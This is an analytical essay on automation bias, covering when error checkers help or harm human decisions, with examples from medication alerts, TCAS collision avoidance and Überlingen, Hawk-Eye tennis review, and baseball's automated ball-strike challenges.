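A simple formula shows how much carelessness a checker can absorb before it stops being useful. Let h be the share of decisions that people get wrong unless a flag makes them reconsider, s the checker's sensitivity, and a the heeding rate. Let f be the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right decisions that the checker flags, and c the share of false alarms after which people abandon a right decision. (This c is the quantity called w in earlier sections. It is not the cost of an interruption, which was c in the rule for when to warn.) Then

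total error = h(1 − s·a) + (1 − h)·f·c.

The first term counts wrong decisions that survive the check, and the second counts right decisions that the check spoils.

Suppose people working alone make errors in 2% of decisions, and the checker has s = 0.9, a = 0.5, f = 0.05 and c = 0.1. The first term is 0.02 × 0.55, or 1.10%. The second is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.49%. The total is 1.59%, so the checker reduces errors by about a fifth, provided people stay as careful as before.

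If they don't, h rises. Writing h₀ for the error rate without a checker, the gain disappears when h reaches

(h₀ − f·c) / (1 − s·a − f·c),

which is 0.015 / 0.545, or about 2.75%. People who would have made 20 errors in 1,000 decisions need only make 28 for the checker to be useless. How much room there is depends heavily on the heeding rate.

| Heeding rate | Total error if people stay as careful as before | Highest h at which the checker still helps |
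| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.31% | None: it already does harm |
| 30% | 1.95% | 2.07% |
| 50% | 1.59% | 2.75% |
| 90% | 0.87% | 8.1% |

The experiments suggest how far h might rise, because people's mistakes on errors the checker misses show how careful they are with it in place. Lyell and colleagues' students missed 58% more dangerous drugs when the checker was silent than when they had no checker. In the mammogram study, the increase was 46% for cancers the checker left unmarked. Both figures exceed 38%, the largest rise in h that the checker in the example can offset. But the participants in these studies missed about half of the errors even without help, and nobody knows whether a doctor with a 2% error rate would become careless in the same proportion. Lyell and colleagues' students also heeded about nine in ten correct alerts, and at that rate h could quadruple before the checker's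 benefit was gone.

The assumed c of 0.1 may be too low. With everything else unchanged, the checker causes more errors than it prevents once people give in to more than 18% of false alarms. At 60%, close to what the students did, the total error would be 4%, twice the rate with no checker. Experience seems to make a large difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 to 7 out of 30. They fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. A reader who stops calling a scan unremarkable has not yet diagnosed an aneurysm, so these figures probably overstate c.

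A checker can also make experienced people's decisions worse, even if nobody becomes careless. In the example, it causes more errors than it corrects when h is below about 1.1%. A hospital might therefore show an alert to trainees but not to specialists. But the formula counts all errors equally. A checker can be worth having at a much lower h if the errors it catches are far more harmful than the ones it causes.

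Improving the checker helps less if people become less careful in response. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 95% lowers the total error from 1.59% to 1.54%, and an increase in h from 2% to 2.1% cancels that gain. Harvard D3 describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened job applications with AI of differing quality. Those with a visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and verified its output, while those with a better one worked faster and delegated more. Hospitals therefore have to measure h again after each upgrade.

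### When people and the checker miss the same errors

The s in the formula is the checker's sensitivity to the errors people actually make, which can be much lower than its sensitivity on a test set. The mammogram study allows a rough estimate of the difference. The software had correctly marked a third of the 30 cancers. Clinicians working without it missed about ten cancers each, and on average the software had marked only one of those ten. The researchers chose the cases to include many software failures, so the overlap between the software's misses and the clinicians' is probably smaller in ordinary screening. But the overlap has a general cause, which is that faint tumors in dense tissue are hard for both to detect.

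If s in the example is 0.6 for the errors doctors actually make, the total error is 1.89% instead of 1.59%, and the gain disappears when h reaches 2.16%. A checker with modest overall accuracy can help more than this if it makes different mistakes from people. Software never misreads a dose of 50 mg as 5 mg out of tiredness, so it may catch nearly all errors of that kind.

Reliance can also create a new overlap. Suppose doctors who used to ask every patient about allergies stop because the software checks for them. They will now miss the allergies that nobody recorded, which the software can't catch either. If they had instead stopped checking dose arithmetic, little would have changed. A rise in h is therefore most dangerous when people become less careful about things the checker cannot detect.

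### Before, during or after the decision

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI with mammograms. The AI can sort them by risk before anyone reads them, assist the radiologist during the reading, or replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram separately. There is a similar choice about when to use a checker.

| | Before the decision | During it | After it |
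| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person knows while deciding | Whether the software found anything | Whether it has found anything so far | Only that a check will follow |
| How silence can cause errors | The person expects to find nothing | The person waits for a prompt instead of searching | The person leaves errors for the checker to catch |
| Record of the person's own judgment | None | Mixed with the software's influence | Complete |

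People's judgments can move toward information they see before or while making a decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' assessments shifted toward the AI's predictions whether or not those were accurate. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which protected them from its errors but may have led them to disregard some good advice.

A veto-only checker avoids this because it acts only after the person has decided, but it does not make people careful. Lyell and colleagues' students entered each prescription before any alert could appear, and they still missed far more errors when the checker failed, presumably because they knew it was there. The clinicians in the mammogram study were also told to examine the films before looking at the marks. Expecting a check does not always have this effect; tennis officials, discussed in a later section, are an exception.

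The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which timing causes the fewest errors. The evidence favors checking after the person decides, since this removes one of the two problems and preserves a record of the person's decision. The strongest version uses the software as an independent second reader, because the first reader decides without seeing its output and a colleague can settle disagreements. How the software shows that it found no problems probably matters too. A green tick reading "no problems found" invites more trust than a blank screen, and it would be misleading if the software could not fully check the order.

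### Remedies

Training helps people reject a checker's wrong flags, but apparently doesn't help them notice problems when the checker is silent. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. One group received the usual training, a second was also told to verify every instruction from the aid, and a third was told this and taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the group with the usual training. But none of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction nor adding a second crew member affected either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusion about training and crews.

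A reminder attached to a message can't help when there is no message. The failure of the second crew member is more worrying, because many organizations count on a second person to catch what software misses. But the second student also had multiplication problems to do and shared responsibility with the first. A colleague who has to give a separate answer, as in Berger and colleagues' procedure, may be more useful than one who watches the same screen.

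Holding people accountable may not reduce their reliance on automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly airline-type cockpit scenarios and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A hospital that tells doctors they remain responsible for every order should not assume that they will check more.

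Asking people whether they have verified something does not reliably show whether they did, either. Pilots in that study sometimes remembered seeing confirming signs that were not there. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes another simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterward that the warning alone would not be enough.

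Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *First Impressions* (2026) cites a related finding that guided reflection combined with explanations reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. These findings concern advisers and don't transfer easily to a checker, because the person already decides first and does so carelessly, knowing a check will follow. A hospital could adapt the idea by making doctors commit to their reasoning as well as the order, for instance by entering the patient's allergies from memory or conversation before prescribing a penicillin. This takes time, so it would suit only a few dangerous drugs, and somebody would have to test whether it works.

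Simply telling users what the checker did not examine may not be enough. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians who saw a clear message and confirmed that they understood it still undertreated. A message that requires a specific action, such as "No weight on record: confirm the dose for this child", might work better than a general statement that the software has made no judgment, because the doctor cannot proceed without supplying what is missing. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a message.

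Checking also has to be easy. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. The ordering screen should therefore show the allergy list and the latest test results, so that a doctor can check them at a glance even when the AI raises no objection.

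No remedy has reliably stopped people from relying on a checker's silence, so it may be better to decide where they are allowed to. A hospital can tell doctors that the software recalculates every dose, so they need not repeat the arithmetic. It can also tell them that the software cannot detect unrecorded allergies, and require them to ask the patient about allergies as a separate step. Doctors will save effort somewhere, and this at least directs them to save it on the checks the software does best.

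## What override rates show

The figure researchers most often publish about a checker's objections is the override rate, the share of objections after which the person goes ahead anyway. The rate shows very little on its own, because overriding a false alarm is the right response. It is usually high for medication alerts, and many papers treat a high rate as a sign of failure.

### Twenty years of high rates

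In a review, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reported nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies. Some more recent figures are near the top of that range. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where the override rate was 95%. The software there generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

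Narrower alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients whose records already listed such a painkiller and 4% for everyone else, the latter calculated from the published counts. Rheumatologists overrode 57% of their alerts, and emergency clinicians overrode 4%. A hospital with many long-term pain patients would therefore report a higher override rate from the same software.

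### The same rate from careful and careless doctors

In the earlier example of 10,000 drug orders, doctors receive 585 flags, of which 90 are correct and 495 are false alarms. If careful doctors accept every correct flag and override every false one, their override rate is 495 out of 585, or 85%. If careless doctors override all 90 correct flags and 405 of the false alarms, but accept the other 90 false alarms, their override rate is also 85%. In that case, the checker has prevented no errors and has turned 90 right decisions into wrong ones.

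| | Correct flags (90) | False alarms (495) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor changes the order | An error prevented. Careful doctors: 90. Careless doctors: 0 | A right decision abandoned. Careful doctors: 0. Careless doctors: 90 |
| The doctor overrides | An error goes through. Careful doctors: 0. Careless doctors: 90 | A right decision kept. Careful doctors: 495. Careless doctors: 405 |

Two rates separate these groups. The heeding rate is 100% for the careful doctors and 0% for the careless ones. The share of false alarms after which people abandon a right decision is 0% for the careful doctors and 18% for the careless ones. A hospital that reports both rates, along with the share of flags that are correct, gives its readers all the information in the table.

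A hospital that knows how many flags are correct can use the override rate to set a limit on the heeding rate. If the doctors in the example overrode 95% of their flags, that would be about 556 overrides. At most 495 of those could be false alarms, so the doctors must have ignored at least 61 correct flags, and their heeding rate would be a third at best. At the hospital where harmful orders are ten times rarer, about 98% of flags are false, so doctors who overrode only 95% would be heeding some false alarms.

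### Counting the appropriate overrides

Many researchers also ask reviewers whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was between 63% and 100% for allergy alerts, but between 0% and 95% for drug interaction alerts. At the two Saudi hospitals, however, reviewers found that allergy alerts were among those that doctors most often overrode wrongly.

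The share of appropriate overrides can be high even when people heed very few correct flags. The careless doctors above heeded none, but 405 of their 495 overrides were of false alarms, so a reviewer would call 82% of their overrides appropriate.

Real figures raise the same problem. In an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues that the review covers, clinicians overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 82% of these overrides appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, clinicians accepted about eight and inappropriately overrode about 17. Even if all eight accepted alerts were correct, the clinicians heeded only about a third of the alerts that deserved it. In general, if R is the override rate and A is the share of overrides judged appropriate, the heeding rate can be no higher than

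(1 − R) / (1 − R + R(1 − A)).

This treats every inappropriate override as a correct flag ignored, which is roughly what reviewers mean by the word.

Reviewers also have to examine the alerts that doctors accepted to find out how often doctors actually heed them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* used random samples of both accepted and overridden alerts. It also counted an alert as overridden if the physician accepted it but then ordered the same drug for the same patient within 48 hours, which many did. A log that records only the first click would count those alerts as heeded.

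### Who judges, and on what evidence

Twelve of the studies in the 2020 review identify their reviewers, and nine of those used pharmacists, alone or with others. The reviewers usually work from written criteria based on guidelines and published studies. They read the patient's chart and decide whether it supports the doctor's reason for overriding. For example, they accept "Patient has tolerated this before" if the record shows an earlier prescription of the same drugs.

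Reviewers on the same team agreed well, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But reviewers who apply the same criteria can agree and still be wrong, and other teams may use different criteria. Two of the studies covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. One judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate and the other 68%. The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Differences between the alerts may explain part of the gap, but differences in criteria probably explain some of it too.

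Hindsight can also bias reviewers, because the chart shows them whether the patient came to harm. An override that ended badly looks more like a mistake than an identical one that didn't. This complicates the best evidence that inappropriate overrides are dangerous. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This sixfold difference is too large to dismiss and suggests that reviewers were identifying a real risk. It does not show how much harm doctors would have prevented by heeding the alerts, because the patients in the first group may also have been sicker.

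A hospital can limit hindsight by hiding everything that entered the chart after the order. But then the reviewer can't see whether the doctor followed through on the most common reason for an override, a plan to monitor the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that this was the reason for 43.9% of overrides, and only later entries can show whether anyone ordered the blood test. One reviewer could judge the decision from the earlier record, and another could check the follow-up.

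The recorded reasons for overrides are poor evidence. Doctors choose them from a menu in the middle of other work, and the quickest choice may not be the true one. In the same study, 19.7% of overrides had "other" as the reason, and only 3.6% had an explanation in the doctor's own words. The two Saudi hospitals recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

Some overrides may not be refusals of the alert's advice. At the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, 33% of the override reasons were "will monitor as recommended" and 27% were "will adjust the dose as recommended". The software counted these doctors as overriding the alert even if they then did what it advised. If they didn't follow through, the recorded reason hides the fact that they ignored a correct alert.

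### An instruction that pilots must follow

Aviation has tried the opposite policy with resolution advisories, which are mandatory instructions from an airliner's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS chooses an instruction in two steps. It first projects the results of a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks a direction. It then projects the results of the available instructions in that direction, such as leveling off or descending at a certain rate, and selects one. Both projections assume that the pilot will react after five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

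TCAS therefore does more than veto, since it can instruct the pilot to climb. A few of its instructions are close to a veto, such as "monitor vertical speed", which only forbids certain rates of climb or descent.

According to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, pilots must respond to a collision-avoidance instruction within five seconds, or within two and a half if the instruction changes, and must never maneuver the opposite way. They may disregard an instruction only if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, and stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take priority. The rule is strict partly because a pilot who thinks the other aircraft is safely in view has little chance of telling whether it is the one that triggered the instruction, and partly because each crew's maneuver relies on the other crew following its own instruction.

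### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, after only one crew followed its TCAS instruction. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same altitude. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing descended, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated the order to descend. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

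Rules and manuals at the time were inconsistent about whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. *AIRHILT* (2025) notes that the accident reinforced the principle that TCAS takes precedence. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must comply with TCAS at once, even if air traffic control has told them something else.

The rule requires crews to follow TCAS instructions, but the designers also changed the software so that it no longer relies on them doing so. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse its instructions when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude while both climbed or both descended. Version 7.1 detects when one crew is not complying and reverses the other crew's instruction, if at least four seconds remain. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) attributes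 this ability partly to Überlingen.

### How often pilots comply

Estimates of disobedience vary as widely as override rates do. Keyword searches of incident databases suggested that crews failed to follow 4% of instructions worldwide and 1% in Europe. A 2017 EUROCONTROL survey suggested a rate of about 11%, and European data from 2011 suggested 35%. An earlier study cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) found that pilots complied only partly in 64% of cases and went the wrong way in 23%.

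The most detailed recent measurement is in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), which used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. It examined 1,176 collision-avoidance instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots followed 38% of them under the strict method, which checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds.

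That method is too strict. A pilot in level flight who receives an instruction to descend, reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at the standard rate needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required vertical speed. The designers of TCAS assume this response, yet it would fail the test. A more lenient method is to check whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as it could have in the time.

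| Response after eight seconds, lenient method | Share of instructions |
| --- | --- |
| Followed | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 31% |
| No response | 9% |
| Excessive | 4% |
| Wrong direction | 1% |

The strict method classed 34% of responses as wrong-way, according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. Many of these came from aircraft that were still slowing a fast climb or descent. Pilots complied with 38%, 55% or 86% of the instructions, depending on the definition of compliance.

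Compliance also varied with the kind of instruction. By the lenient method, pilots followed more than 60% of instructions to level off, but only about a third of those to climb or descend. Compliance was lowest among crews in level flight, who received 38 instructions to climb or descend, followed two and did not respond to 24.

Instructions to level off are easier to obey because the crew often intended to level off anyway. When an aircraft climbs quickly toward an altitude 1,000 feet below another one, TCAS has no information that the climbing aircraft will stop there. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports that 66% of instructions are to level off, and that TCAS can issue these even when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly. Such an instruction is usually unnecessary, like an alert to a doctor about a problem already being handled.

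Crews who disobey TCAS rarely collide with another aircraft, since controllers and luck keep most aircraft apart. IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025*, from the airlines' trade association, counts three midair collisions between 2016 and 2025. But disobeying does bring aircraft closer together. In a small sample of close encounters where TCAS ordered a descent, the aircraft passed 407 feet apart vertically on average when the crew complied (four cases), 295 feet when the response was inadequate (12 cases) and 60 feet when the crew went the wrong way (two cases). In EUROCONTROL's 2017 study, two of the seven most serious losses of separation involved crews who did not follow the TCAS instruction.

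### Why pilots deviate

EUROCONTROL's survey drew 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. Among 131 reasons given for not following an instruction, the most common was that the pilot could see the other aircraft (45%). In 15% of cases the instruction ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the ground was too close. Distrust of the system accounted for only 5% of the reasons, and a contradictory instruction from a controller for 4%. EUROCONTROL thinks about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate.

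Pilots thus deviate for much the same reason as doctors: they believe they have information the machine lacks. But a pilot has only seconds to judge where a light in the sky is heading, while a doctor has time to check the record. Nearly half of the instructions that pilots reported not following came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. At low altitude, pilots more often have other traffic in view and are busy with a landing they would rather not abandon.

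The survey probably misses many weak responses. A pilot who descends too gently may remember having complied, which would help explain why the survey gives 11% and the radar data 45%.

### What the comparison with medicine supports

| | Medication alerts | TCAS instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | Up to several per order | About one per 6,500 flight hours |
| Accuracy | Often irrelevant to the patient | Often issued when separation is adequate |
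| Time to respond | Usually enough to consult the record | Five seconds |
| Practice | Mostly in daily work | A test every year for about 90% of pilots |
| Duty | The doctor may override, often with a reason | The pilot must obey unless it is unsafe |

A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive a TCAS instruction about once every nine years, so the alert fatigue that doctors describe can hardly be the main reason pilots disobey. Although the instructions are rare and pilots are trained and legally required to follow them, almost half of the responses are late, weak or absent. Most pilots do move the aircraft in the right direction, whereas doctors override most medication alerts.

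A high override rate does not justify making doctors obey their software. Requiring pilots to follow TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, makes sense because it usually has better information than the crew in the few seconds available, and because two crews using their own judgment may both climb or both descend. A doctor with time to read the chart often has better information than the checker. Where most flags are false, requiring doctors to follow them all would lower the override rate but spoil many good decisions.

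### What makes people heed more

The strongest evidence from medicine is still the Philadelphia warfarin trial, where blocking the order made clinicians about four times as likely to drop the drug but delayed treatment for four patients. A password is a milder obstacle. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes its use at Hokkaido University Hospital, where physicians had to enter one to override certain interaction alerts. Any such obstacle slows justified overrides as much as reckless ones, so a hospital that adds one should measure both rates in the four-cell table.

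Making alerts more relevant avoids that trade-off. Clinicians overrode the narrow painkiller alert far less often than the broad alerts at the Saudi hospitals, but these were different alerts in different hospitals, so the gap doesn't show how much narrowing an alert would reduce overrides. Some of the gap may exist because a larger share of the narrow alert's flags were correct, without any difference in how doctors responded to correct flags or to incorrect ones.

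Clear wording helps people who want to comply. Version 7.0 of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not specify the maneuver, and many pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". In the radar study, by the lenient method, one of 759 responses to this instruction went the wrong way. Nobody had measured responses to the old phrase the same way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

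Surprise in training may also matter. In EUROCONTROL's survey, about 15% of pilots who were told beforehand about the TCAS exercise in their simulator sessions reported failing to follow a real instruction, compared with about 10% of those who were not told. The difference may partly reflect better training in other respects at airlines that run unannounced exercises, but the change costs little. A hospital could similarly insert test alerts in simulated cases without telling doctors which ones are false.

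The most radical remedy is to let the autopilot fly the maneuver. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that steers the aircraft to the required vertical speed while the crew monitors it and can take over. An analysis of more than 130,000 flights by Airbus A350 and A380 aircraft found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases. At one instruction per 6,500 hours, and assuming eight-hour flights, there would be only about 160 cases in total. The percentage measures crews' willingness to let the autopilot act, not how well it flew. When Airbus published the figures, before May 2022, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function switched on.

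This reverses the roles, because the machine now acts on its own instruction unless the pilot stops it. That suits a maneuver that lasts seconds and that the crew can cancel, but it turns an instruction into an automatic intervention, which has to be accurate.

Airbus also offers a function that makes many TCAS instructions unnecessary. When TCAS first warns of nearby traffic as the aircraft nears its intended altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision. The medical equivalent would be an ordering screen that fills in the right dose for a patient with weak kidneys, so the checker has nothing to flag.

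## How people decide when they expect to be checked

A checker can change people's decisions even if it never objects, because people know it is there. In the experiments on complacency, people took less care when they expected software to catch their mistakes. People may also decide differently to avoid being corrected. A doctor who dislikes alerts could prescribe a drug that never triggers one, even if it suits the patient less well. Researchers can measure such responses unusually well in sports officials, because cameras can show afterward whether each decision was right.

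### Tennis before and after Hawk-Eye

Tennis introduced Hawk-Eye review in March 2006. When a player challenged a call, a stadium screen showed everyone where the ball had landed. Each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when Hawk-Eye upheld the call. Almog and colleagues compared the officials' initial calls in 109 men's singles matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it.

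The effect of a check on human decisions is usually hard to measure. Almog and colleagues give the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may also have information the algorithm lacks. Tennis calls are easier to assess because the ball lands either in or out, and officials have hardly any private information that could justify a different call. Hawk-Eye tracks the ball with an average error of 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the ball's width. At some tournaments, it was already recording every bounce before challenges were introduced, so the researchers could judge officials by the same standard before and after the change.

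These records did not include the officials' calls, so the researchers worked them out from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out but won the point, for example, an official must have called it in. Separate lists of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

### More close balls called in

Before review was introduced, officials mistakenly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for differences between the matches. The rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower for balls up to 20 mm inside the line and 7.7 points lower for balls 20 to 40 mm inside. Chance alone would produce a change as large as the 4.1-point drop about a quarter of the time, but it would rarely produce the whole pattern of more mistakes outside the line and fewer inside it.

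Officials were not detectably less accurate overall with review. Within 100 mm of the line, their rate of initial mistakes was 1.1 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. For shots other than serves, the rate fell by 2.3 points from 13.6%, which is more suggestive but still not conclusive. For serves, the average rate did not change, but officials made fewer mistakes on serves landing 20 to 100 mm from the line and more on those within 20 mm, where the rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

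Students and clinicians in earlier experiments apparently became complacent, but officials did not. One reason may be that reversals were public. Another may be that officials could not count on a correction, because a player had to challenge first. Review corrected only 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls within 100 mm of the line. Greater care may also help more with ordinary shots, which averaged 83 km/h, than with serves, which averaged 150 km/h.

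### Why officials might prefer one mistake

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid the mistake that was more awkward to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, play continues, and when Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the challenger wins the point with little left to dispute. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so when Hawk-Eye reverses it, the chair umpire has to judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that ruling too.

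Officials' behavior within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls in, and after it reversed an "in" call, they called fewer in. The response to each additional reversal was 8.9 points larger when the mistaken call had been "out". Officials also moved toward the kind of mistake that players more often got corrected, so they were not simply trying to minimize the chance of a reversal.

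Officials may instead have learned that they had been calling too many balls out. Before review, they called in only 42.8% of the balls that landed within 20 mm of the line. If half of those balls were in, officials were wrong about roughly 39% of the ones just inside the line, compared with 25% of the ones just outside. With review, these rates were about 35% and 34%. A neutral official who had learned from Hawk-Eye would make the two mistakes about equally often, as these officials did. But learning does not explain why they got worse at calling the closest serves. The study cannot separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

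The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned tournaments to use review, and only seven tournaments in the data lacked it, nearly all of them earlier than the rest. Something else could have changed in the meantime, although an official involved in introducing Hawk-Eye told the researchers that training, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had stayed much the same. When the researchers compared only events they could observe both with and without review, the shift toward "in" calls shrank by about a third, and chance alone would produce a shift that large about 15% of the time. A shift is still the most likely reading, but its size is uncertain.

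### What review was worth

An organization deciding whether to buy a checker can misjudge its benefit by applying it to the mistakes people make now, as Almog and colleagues show. The table gives mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Left after review, if officials had called as before | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
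| Initial mistakes with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Left after review, given how officials actually called | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

The second row applies the correction rates of 34% and 22% to the mistakes officials made without review, which gives an estimate of 10.2 remaining mistakes. Only 9.0 actually remained, because officials under review made fewer mistakes to begin with. If all mistakes are equally harmful and correcting them has no downside, the benefit of review was about a third larger than this estimate implies.

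The value of review depends on how much more harm a mistaken "in" call does than a mistaken "out" call. Compared with the simple estimate, officials' actual behavior left 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. These differences cancel out if a mistaken "in" call does about four times as much harm (1.57 / 0.39 ≈ 4). Above that ratio, review is worth less than the simple estimate, even though fewer mistakes remain in total.

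Suppose a mistaken "out" call costs $400 and a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000. In 2007, Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week, and Almog and colleagues assume 625 close calls in that time. By the simple estimate, review saves about $51,800, which is more than the $50,000 price. With officials' actual behavior, it saves about $46,000, so it still prevents some harm but not enough to cover that price.

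Correcting a mistake can also do harm, as when players have to replay a point. If a correction does as much harm as the mistake it fixes, the simple estimate puts the value of review at zero. Review could still be worthwhile because officials made 1.4 fewer initial mistakes per 100 calls. But that drop comes from the raw figures, and after adjusting for differences between matches it is smaller and may be due to chance. The table is therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of Hawk-Eye's value.

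The break-even formula for complacency has the same limitation as the simple estimate when some mistakes are more serious than others. It uses a single error rate, h, which can stay constant even as serious mistakes replace minor ones. An organization therefore has to estimate the rate of each kind of mistake separately, before and after launch.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball adopted a similar check in 2026, the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS). When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and they must do so immediately. ABS tracks the pitch with cameras, and its ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges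 and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, a team that starts an extra inning with no challenges left gets one more.

*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes the league's seven years of experiments. The league tested having cameras make every call but did not adopt it. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and only 8% wanted full automation. The league also changed the strike zone. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional space that depends on the batter's stance, while ABS uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set by the batter's height. Umpires in 2026 therefore had to adjust to the new zone and to challenges at the same time.

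Players made 10,557 challenges over the full regular season, or 4.35 per game, and ABS reversed 54% of the challenged calls (Associated Press, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

This does not mean that umpires were wrong half the time, because players chose to challenge calls that looked wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 983 games from the second half of the season, in which players challenged only about 3% of the eligible calls. Their choices also depended on the stakes. In the season's first 4,452 challenges, players won 59% of those on the first pitch to a batter but only 38% of those on a full count, when one more ball or strike ends the batter's turn.

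A high success rate does not show that players challenge well, either. Let q be the chance that the call is wrong, G the runs a team can expect to gain from a reversal, and L the expected runs it gives up later if it loses the challenge. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' rule is to challenge when

qG > (1 − q)L.

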